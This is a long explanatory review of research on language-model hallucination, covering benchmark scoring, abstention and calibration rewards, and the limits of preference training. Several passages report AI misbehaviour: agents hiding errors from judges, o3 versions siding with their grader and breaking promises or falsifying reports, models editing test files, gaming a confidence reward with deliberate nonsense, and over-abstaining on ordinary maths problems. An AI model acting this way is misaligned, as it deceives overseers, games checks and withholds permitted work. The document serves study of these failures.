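The *Nature* paper grew out of a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). The preprint opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

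"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with pretraining. It proves that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of telling true statements from random false ones. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't tell a person's true birthday from a false one if it has never seen the true one. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate. Models rarely invent a country's capital because capitals appear many times in the data.

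Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

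Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the others from the *Nature* paper.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeated for *Nature* | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
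| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeated, with an instruction to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both of the ordinary comparisons, but it gave 2.9 times as many wrong answers in the first and 3.7 times as many in the second. When the instructions said that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. It answered about 62 per cent more of the questions in the set, but only around one in eleven of these extra answers was right, so it had been declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong.

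The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues infer the influence of leaderboards from the way benchmarks are scored. They did not measure how much less a model would guess if its developer had used different benchmarks. Studies that use right-or-wrong scoring directly as a training reward provide the best experimental evidence that it eliminates abstention.

### The penalty at which guessing stops paying

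The obvious remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, and the model has a probability p of being right. The average score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Suppose the model is 40 per cent likely to be right. With no penalty for a wrong answer (λ = 0), answering scores 0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. With λ = 1, answering scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. At this penalty, it should abstain whenever it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent.

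Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Giving wrong answers 0 and abstentions λ/(1 + λ), which is half a point when λ is 1, produces the same threshold without negative marks.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers changes the SimpleQA ranking. In the repeated test without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini for any penalty λ above about 0.08. At λ = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −5 and o4-mini scores −56 on a scale from −100 to 100, so either would have done better by never answering, which scores zero.

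### Putting the scoring rule in the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for the load a lift can carry may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

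One test of the idea used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a simple method of reducing errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question included the grading rule, the method improved GPT-5's score both with no penalty (0.50 to 0.51) and with a penalty of 1 (0.18 to 0.30). The other three models showed the same pattern.

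The gain with no penalty didn't come from abstaining, which can't help when errors aren't penalised. In that condition, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment shows that open rubrics stop penalising a method that adapts to the stakes, but not that abstaining preserves accuracy.

Simply stating the rule also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

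Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Their scoring also doesn't account for useful hedged replies such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912". Researchers who used the penalty as a training reward raise a more fundamental objection, that a rule that would make a rational test-taker abstain at the right moments doesn't necessarily train a network to do so.

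### Rewarding abstention directly

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule with λ = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with others sampled for the same question. Right answers earned 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else.

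The difference matters most when a model can't answer the question. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. With the right-or-wrong reward, they all score −1, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the group average and become more likely. In groups that also contained a right answer, abstaining became less common during training, so the reward didn't simply teach the model to abstain more.

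The models were trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on four. The table gives Llama's average results when it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" for questions beyond the model | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
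| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers, but the model trained with it stopped abstaining altogether. Compared with that model, TruthRL gave up one right answer for every seven or eight wrong ones it avoided. When the models could consult retrieved documents, TruthRL gave up one right answer for every three or four wrong ones it avoided.

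RLHF changed the abstention rate by between −2 and +7 points across both models, with and without documents, whereas the right-or-wrong reward reduced it to 2 per cent or less every time. In these experiments, then, the models lost the habit of abstaining through rewards for accuracy rather than through preferences, although RLHF did not make them reliable.

For R-Tuning, the supervised method in the third row, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the correct response. The resulting model abstained about as often as the TruthRL model but was right much less often. It also abstained on unrelated tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 83 per cent of the questions, but the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91 per cent. The TruthRL model declined 3 per cent and solved 85 per cent.

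Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. An abstention reward of −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25 per cent, and one of 0.5 raises it to 75 per cent, when right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1. Llama's behaviour on CRAG, when it was given documents, changed as the theory predicts.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
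| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, but they measure success by right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what that reward trains the model to maximise. Other users, such as a hospital, might prefer the results in the last row.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Che and colleagues show that a model trained with a larger penalty can stop answering even questions it reliably gets right.

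Suppose a developer sets λ to 4.5, which makes the threshold 82 per cent. The model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half the training questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest. It should answer the first half, where it would gain an average of 0.45 per question, and decline the second, where it would lose an average of 3.4. But at first it answers nearly everything, and its losses on the second half far exceed its gains on the first. If the same parameters control its willingness to answer both kinds of question, training reduces that willingness for both.

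The model could in principle learn later to distinguish questions it should answer from those it shouldn't, but by then it almost always says "I don't know" and has almost stopped learning. Training can reward an answer only when the model gives one. If P is the probability of answering, the learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, and about 2,500 times smaller when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, most groups in GRPO give no signal, because every sampled reply is "I don't know" and gets the same score. Discarding these groups and sampling more doesn't solve the problem, because the expected learning per sampled reply stays the same.

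The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, which answered most questions, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P), as the reward signal and disappears along with it. The total penalty for abstaining is also small. If the reference model answers 88 per cent of questions, abstaining on every question gives a divergence of about 2.1, which at β = 0.01 is a penalty of 0.02. By comparison, answering everything in the example loses about 1.5 points a question.

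A developer who watches only the average reward will see it climb from a negative value towards zero, which looks like steady improvement.

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They tested it on 500 easy questions it had not trained on. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model still had the knowledge, because when the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that those questions caused the drop.

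In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. So the collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL did not collapse because its penalty was only 1 and retrieved documents probably gave answering everything a positive average score. This explanation fits the results with documents better than those without. On CRAG without documents, the Llama model that always answered was right 43 per cent of the time, so always answering lost points on average, yet TruthRL still answered more than half of those questions. A negative average score therefore does not seem to be enough to cause a collapse. Che and colleagues' theory also requires easy and hard questions to share a simple control over whether to answer. Their experiments imposed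 one by making the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they did not test refusals in free text.

### Penalties that disappear in group comparisons

GRPO can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Che and colleagues conclude that once answers have become rare, the model trains as if the penalty λ were 1. A developer who set λ to 9 so that the model would answer only when 90 per cent sure would then be encouraging it to answer when 51 per cent sure.

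This also explains a failed attempt to train models on something like an open rubric. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which each prompt stated a required confidence level and the penalty for errors varied to match. The trained model ignored the stated level. He, He and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that most groups contained only one or two different reward values, so dividing by the standard deviation removed nearly all the information about the size of the penalty.

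Their remedy keeps the subtraction but drops the division. Very large penalties can then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scale down all the rewards for high targets, without changing the threshold. After this training, raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10 to 90 per cent increased the share of questions Qwen3-4B declined from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68 to 81 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy still fell short of the 90 per cent target, so the stated target is not a guarantee.

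### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence. Whoever deploys the model can then hide answers below a chosen confidence level. Che and colleagues recommend this because the model keeps producing answers it can learn from. Training it this way requires a reward for stating confidence honestly, and the simplest candidate can go badly wrong.

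The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is the only penalty, the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right does best by stating c = p, which is why forecasters use the score. Its average reward is then −p(1 − p), or −0.24 when p is 0.4. But the model can get 0, the highest possible reward, by deliberately writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero, because that confidence is accurate even though the answer is useless.

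Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive. Tan and colleagues attribute the combination to Mehul Damani and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025. The average reward becomes

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when the model states its confidence honestly and negative otherwise, so the model still earns the most by being honest. When it does so, the reward is p², which grows as the model becomes more likely to be right. With p = 0.4, an honest attempt earns 0.16, an attempt with a claimed confidence of 90 per cent loses 0.09, and deliberate nonsense earns 0.

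The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward at honest confidence p is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then earns more reward by deliberately answering incorrectly on every question it would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on four sets of test questions. In the third set, they removed two of the source texts at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them.

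| Reward | Easy mathematics (BigMath) | Easy problems in DeepMath | Hard questions with missing sources | Questions with all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95.4% | 53.1% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Right answers, double Brier penalty | 95.3% | 0.00% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | 95.3% | 51.1% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

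With only the Brier penalty, the model almost completely stopped answering. Some models trained with exploitable rewards learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The double penalty ruined accuracy on one dataset, cut it by more than half on another and did no visible harm on the other two, so a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed the problem. The model trained with the balanced reward had accuracy close to that of the model trained only for correctness. On BigMath, its stated confidence was also well calibrated, while the correctness-only model was overconfident.

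The balanced reward does little to encourage right answers on very hard questions, because p² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1 to 2 per cent adds only 0.0003 to the reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a larger bonus for right answers and used 2 in their experiments. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. They estimated confidence from the model's internal activity rather than asking the model to state it, and they cite evidence that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

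Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of zero has no calibration error. Its answers will still mislead a user who ignores the stated confidence, so the model also has to abstain when its confidence is low.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training the answering model with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B and worked on a small scale, with 504 questions in each reinforcement learning run. None of the reinforcement learning changes they tried brought a consistent gain. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector showed 31 per cent of answers, of which 14.5 per cent were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's estimate of whether it was right,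 showed 20 per cent, of which 23 per cent were wrong. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector scored worse than a system that never answered, so a threshold tuned on one kind of question may fail on another.

### Checked answers and preferences

Nearly all of these methods use verifiable rewards, not preferences. TruthRL and the methods of Tan, He and their colleagues compare each answer with a known solution. TruthRL uses another language model to check whether the two match, so the check can be wrong, but nobody is asked which answer they prefer. Terven and colleagues used the same kind of check to label the selector's training examples.

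Preference pairs can also teach a model to abstain. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier method, *LACIE* (2024), that trains on preferences and makes models abstain more when they are unsure. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking is easy to turn into preference pairs, but it doesn't determine how unsure a model should be before it abstains, because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

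Under the Bradley-Terry model, the threshold depends on how consistently judges choose. Suppose they prefer a right answer to an abstention 90 per cent of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer equally often. The two gaps in reward are then equal, so λ is effectively 1, and a model that maximises its average reward should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a confident tone wins over some judges, so that the group prefers the abstention to the wrong answer only 60 per cent of the time, λ falls to about 0.18 and the threshold to 16 per cent. If judges usually prefer the wrong answer to the abstention, the model should always guess. How easily wrong answers persuade the judges therefore determines how cautious the model should be, even though nobody chose that level of caution.

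### Where current models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to separate errors from abstentions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses λ = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores 0. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in the original results scored below zero.

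The best models now score far above that. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. This version leaves out earlier questions that had become too easy.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

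The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent of all the questions. It failed to answer 21 per cent correctly, so its hallucination rate must be roughly 57 per cent. The model is usually right, but when it doesn't know the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it says that it doesn't know.

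On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, which shows that a leading model can decline most of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining almost every question.

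A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it did not get right. If it then learns the answers to the 20 questions it declined, it gets 80 right and still gets 20 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises to 100 per cent. Dividing the wrong answers by all the answers given shows how often the model's answers are false, and this figure falls from 25 to 20 per cent.

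## What preference training can and cannot guarantee about truth

Most of the methods that taught models to abstain compared the models' answers with a known solution. Preference training uses only the judges' choices, so whether it leads to true answers depends on how well the judges can recognise them.

### A conditional guarantee

Under some conditions, preference training is certain to make a model more truthful. Take a single prompt, and suppose that every answer to it is either true or false. The conditions are these:

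- In every pair of a true and a false answer, judges prefer the true one more than half the time.
- The reward model fits those judgements exactly.
- Training reaches the ideal RLHF solution, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β)/Z.

If the model gave both true and false answers before training, its share of true answers then rises, whatever the value of β.

Preference training must raise the odds of a true answer if judges prefer every true answer to every false one more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that judges prefer the first to the second. These log-odds are positive when the first answer is true and the second is false, so every true answer has a higher reward than every false one. The factor exp(r/β) is then also larger for every true answer, so its average over true answers is larger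 than its average over false ones. As with the odds of agreement, training multiplies the odds of a true answer by the ratio of the first average to the second, which is greater than 1.

The judges don't have to be experts. If they prefer the true answer with probability at least q in every pair of a true and a false answer, the model's odds of being right grow by a factor of at least (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). If q is only 55 per cent, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time improves to at least 34 per cent at β = 1 and at least 76 per cent at β = 0.1.

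That still leaves up to 24 per cent of answers false. Guaranteeing 99 per cent accuracy in this example would require a β of about 0.037. But a smaller β also moves the policy further from the answers that a real reward model scores reliably.

The word "every" in the first condition matters because a few extreme answers can outweigh what judges usually prefer, as they did with the reward tilt. Suppose true answers beat 99 per cent of the model's false answers nine times in ten, but lose nine times in ten to the remaining 1 per cent, which are unusually convincing. Judges then pick the true answer in 89 per cent of comparisons. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time before training improves to 92 per cent at β = 1, but falls to 0.4 per cent at β = 0.2 because it gives the convincing false answers almost every time.

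A true answer that the model hardly ever gives is also unlikely to benefit. If its initial probability is one in a million, a 55 per cent majority in its favour raises that to only about seven in a million at β = 0.1, and training on the model's own samples can't reinforce the answer until the model produces it.

Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and DPO can make a preferred answer less likely. Models can also decline to answer. If judges like "I don't know" best, true answers may become rarer overall, though in the ideal solution they still become more likely relative to false ones.

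### Two worlds with the same judgements

If the judges can't recognise the true answer, the guarantee no longer applies. There is also an argument that no better algorithm could make up for this:

1. During preference training, facts about the world affect the model only through the judgements.
2. For some questions, the right answer could differ between two possible worlds in which the judges would make exactly the same judgements.
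3. If training also starts from the same model and prompts, it therefore produces the same model in both worlds.
4. That model answers the question in the same way in both worlds, although an answer that is true in one is false in the other.

Suppose a user asks whether a letter that burned unread in 1700 mentioned a debt. A trained model that answers yes 80 per cent of the time is right 80 per cent of the time if the letter did mention one and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. No model can be right more than half the time in both cases. The argument applies to RLHF, DPO and best-of-N, because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm uses the judgements. The limit resembles the one Kalai and colleagues derived for pretraining, where a model can't distinguish an unseen birthday from any other date.

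The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about how often the premises hold.

**Judges who share the user's misconception.** Judges who believe that Sydney is Australia's capital will prefer that wrong answer. Their labels do more harm than random ones, because the proof of the guarantee also shows that training lowers accuracy when most judges prefer the wrong answer. Suppose each judge votes for what they believe, and the model starts out right 30 per cent of the time. Training at β = 0.1 raises accuracy to 76 per cent if 45 per cent of the judges hold the misconception, but lowers it to 5 per cent if 55 per cent do. Other judges would know the right answer, so the problem here is the choice of judges rather than preference training itself.

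The argument applies best to the burned letter, because nobody can check what it said. Judges can go only by an answer's tone and detail, so they may prefer a confident invention. But if they know that nobody read the letter, they can reward the reply "No one knows", which is true whatever the letter said. The argument therefore rules out teaching the model what the letter said, but not teaching it to abstain.

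**A judge with tools.** A judge who looks up the capital of Australia would make different judgements if the capital were different. The argument then applies only to worlds in which the judge's sources would also be the same. The re-examination of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is close to a direct test of this, because accuracy rose only when both the model and the reward model had the full story.

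**Knowledge from pretraining.** The argument assumes that training starts from the same model in both worlds. But if Australia had a different capital, much of the text on the web would be different, and so would the pretrained model. Judges who can't tell true from false on a topic, and so choose true and false answers equally often, don't change the odds of a true answer, so a model that learned the answer in pretraining will keep giving it.

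Judges might even bring out knowledge that they don't have. If they reward true answers to questions they can check, the model may learn a general habit of stating what it internally represents as true, and apply it to questions they can't check. Chen and colleagues found that training on everyday questions also made biographies more accurate, which suggests that such habits can spread to new topics. But a judge could have checked the claims in both cases with web searches, so the result doesn't show that the habit extends to claims a judge can't verify.

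The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that preference training can't supply a fact reflected in neither the judgements nor the starting model. Whether it brings out facts the model has already learned is a separate question.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a judge who reasons well can reward the wrong behaviour if some of the evidence is missing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for systems that carry out tasks while the judge sees only part of the result. They give the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model consulted.

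If judges see everything and choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons reveal enough about their values to identify the best policy. When judges see only part of the evidence, they have to estimate what happened, and RLHF then rewards behaviour for how good it looks to them.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the judge. It can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. The judge sees only a log file, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

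The table shows the results if the second package installs successfully half the time, and if a judge who sees no mention of that package in the log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure.

| What the agent does | Average real value | Average value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries the second package and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
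| Tries the second package and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. Logging errors would score higher only if the judge were more than 83 per cent sure that a missing log entry meant a hidden failure. In general, if hiding a failure loses the agent r extra points, hiding scores higher as long as the judge's confidence that a failure was hidden is below 5/(5 + r). In simulated training runs, the agent's behaviour changed exactly at the threshold this formula predicts.

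Making judges more suspicious can lead RLHF to favour attempts that the agent should not make. Suppose the second package installs only one time in ten. Trying to install it and logging any error is worth −2.5 on average, compared with 1 for stopping after the driver, so the agent should stop. But if the judge is 90 per cent sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure, stopping appears to the judge to be worth −4.4. RLHF then selects the agent that tries the installation, because a logged error shows that the agent did not hide the failure.

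Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful attempt to look honest "overjustification". They prove that if the policy RLHF selects is not the best one, and the best one doesn't look best to the judge, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. It looks better than the best policy but is worse, which can happen only if the judge overestimates its results more or underestimates them less. The result also covers DPO, and it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

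A developer who knew exactly what the judge would infer from each log could try to correct for those inferences. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. The corrected version chose the right one in three, although they attributed one of these to luck. It still hid errors in the case shown in the table, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The judge's comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, adding 10 points to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of the comparisons, but it changes what the agent should do. This resembles the two-worlds argument, except that the judge's values differ instead of the facts.

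These examples are deliberately tiny and use simulated judges, so they don't show how often such failures occur in practice. The theory also assumes that judges don't know how the agent usually behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

### What the model knows and what a judge would believe

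One remedy that Lang and colleagues suggest is to let judges question the agent about what it did, but this helps only if the agent answers honestly. In a 2021 report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu call the problem of getting such honest answers "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but that its training may not lead it to report.

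In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally, but anyone watching the screen still sees a diamond. To make the system report such information, developers could train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they are confident of the answer.

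Two strategies would do well in this training. The system could report what it represents as having happened, or it could predict what a person looking at the screen would believe and report that. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, but different answers when something fools the camera, which is when the developers most need the truth.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if the developers make no mistakes in their labels, training favours neither answering honestly nor predicting what humans believe. If they do make mistakes, predicting human beliefs fits the labels better. If ten of 1,000 labels contain typical human errors, an honest system disagrees with those ten, while a system that perfectly predicts human beliefs matches all 1,000. More labels of the same kind would favour the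 dishonest strategy even more.

Honesty might still be easier for a network to learn, since an honest network wouldn't need a detailed model of human error. But it would need to translate its own representation of the world into terms that people use, and ARC describes finding a way to do this as the core difficulty.

Sycophantic agreement is a simple problem related to this one, in which the model's answer follows the belief the user has just expressed. A model that reported what judges would believe would be harder to detect, because it would give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. Ren and colleagues' method treats consistent answers to neutral questions as the model's beliefs, so it would not identify such a model as dishonest.

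### Versions of o3 that sided with their grader

A model that follows its developers' intentions behaves just like one that follows its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Two copies of the same model were each fine-tuned on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code, while the company's leaders want double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

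The researchers didn't simply put these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. They gave the two parties opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against a fictional European law. Their choices between these other parties changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four tests that the researchers discuss in most detail and less certain in the other two.

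Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early version breaks its promise | Late version breaks its promise |
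|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any of the documents, so the main effect was that believing the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. This is good news only if the model continues to believe that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar difference between the early and late versions.

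To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They suggest that this model had learned its preference less thoroughly than the others. The method also showed a much stronger response to the grader in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

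The results for o3 come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Later versions might also have learned the documents better, although this wouldn't easily explain why only the comparisons involving the grader changed so much. The researchers considered this and several other explanations and found none adequate.

The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. But it measured coding style, broken promises and falsified reports, and the training run was not preference training on human judgements, so it is only indirect evidence that preference training teaches models to tell judges what the judges believe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post, adds that even with a perfect grader, it would be unclear how a model that tries to satisfy its grader would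 behave when nobody is grading it.

### Ways to help the judges

Several methods aim to make judgements depend more closely on the facts, which weakens the assumption that judges would choose the same way whether a claim was true or false.

Verifiable rewards depend most directly on whether an answer is correct. If an equation had a different solution, the answer key would be different too, and the program would reward a different answer. Training with checked answers raised mathematical accuracy in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, and TruthRL more than halved wrong answers from memory in one of its models. But someone has to supply the key, and the check has to measure the right thing. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, along with a second model, by rewarding them for passing automatic tests. Both learned to edit the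 test files, so the reward no longer depended on whether their programs worked.

Developers can also replace human judges with an AI model that follows written principles. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models, which could avoid the biases of human annotators, but they didn't test this. An AI judge may have information that a crowd worker lacks, and a rule against flattery could remove one reason to reward agreement. But a judge instructed to prefer the accurate answer must still identify it, and a model trained on human text may repeat common misconceptions.

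The evidence on AI judges is mixed. DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4o made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to users, while pairs judged by GPT-4.1 made Olmo 3 more likely to do so. Neither comparison isolates the effect of written principles. In factuality tuning, Tian and colleagues got better results from checking claims against Wikipedia than from using a model's own confidence, which suggests access to evidence matters at least as much as the choice of judge.

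Debate and critique leave the decision to a judge but make errors easier to spot. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, while in critique, one model points out flaws in another's work. Both rely on the idea that people can often confirm a mistake they wouldn't have found themselves.

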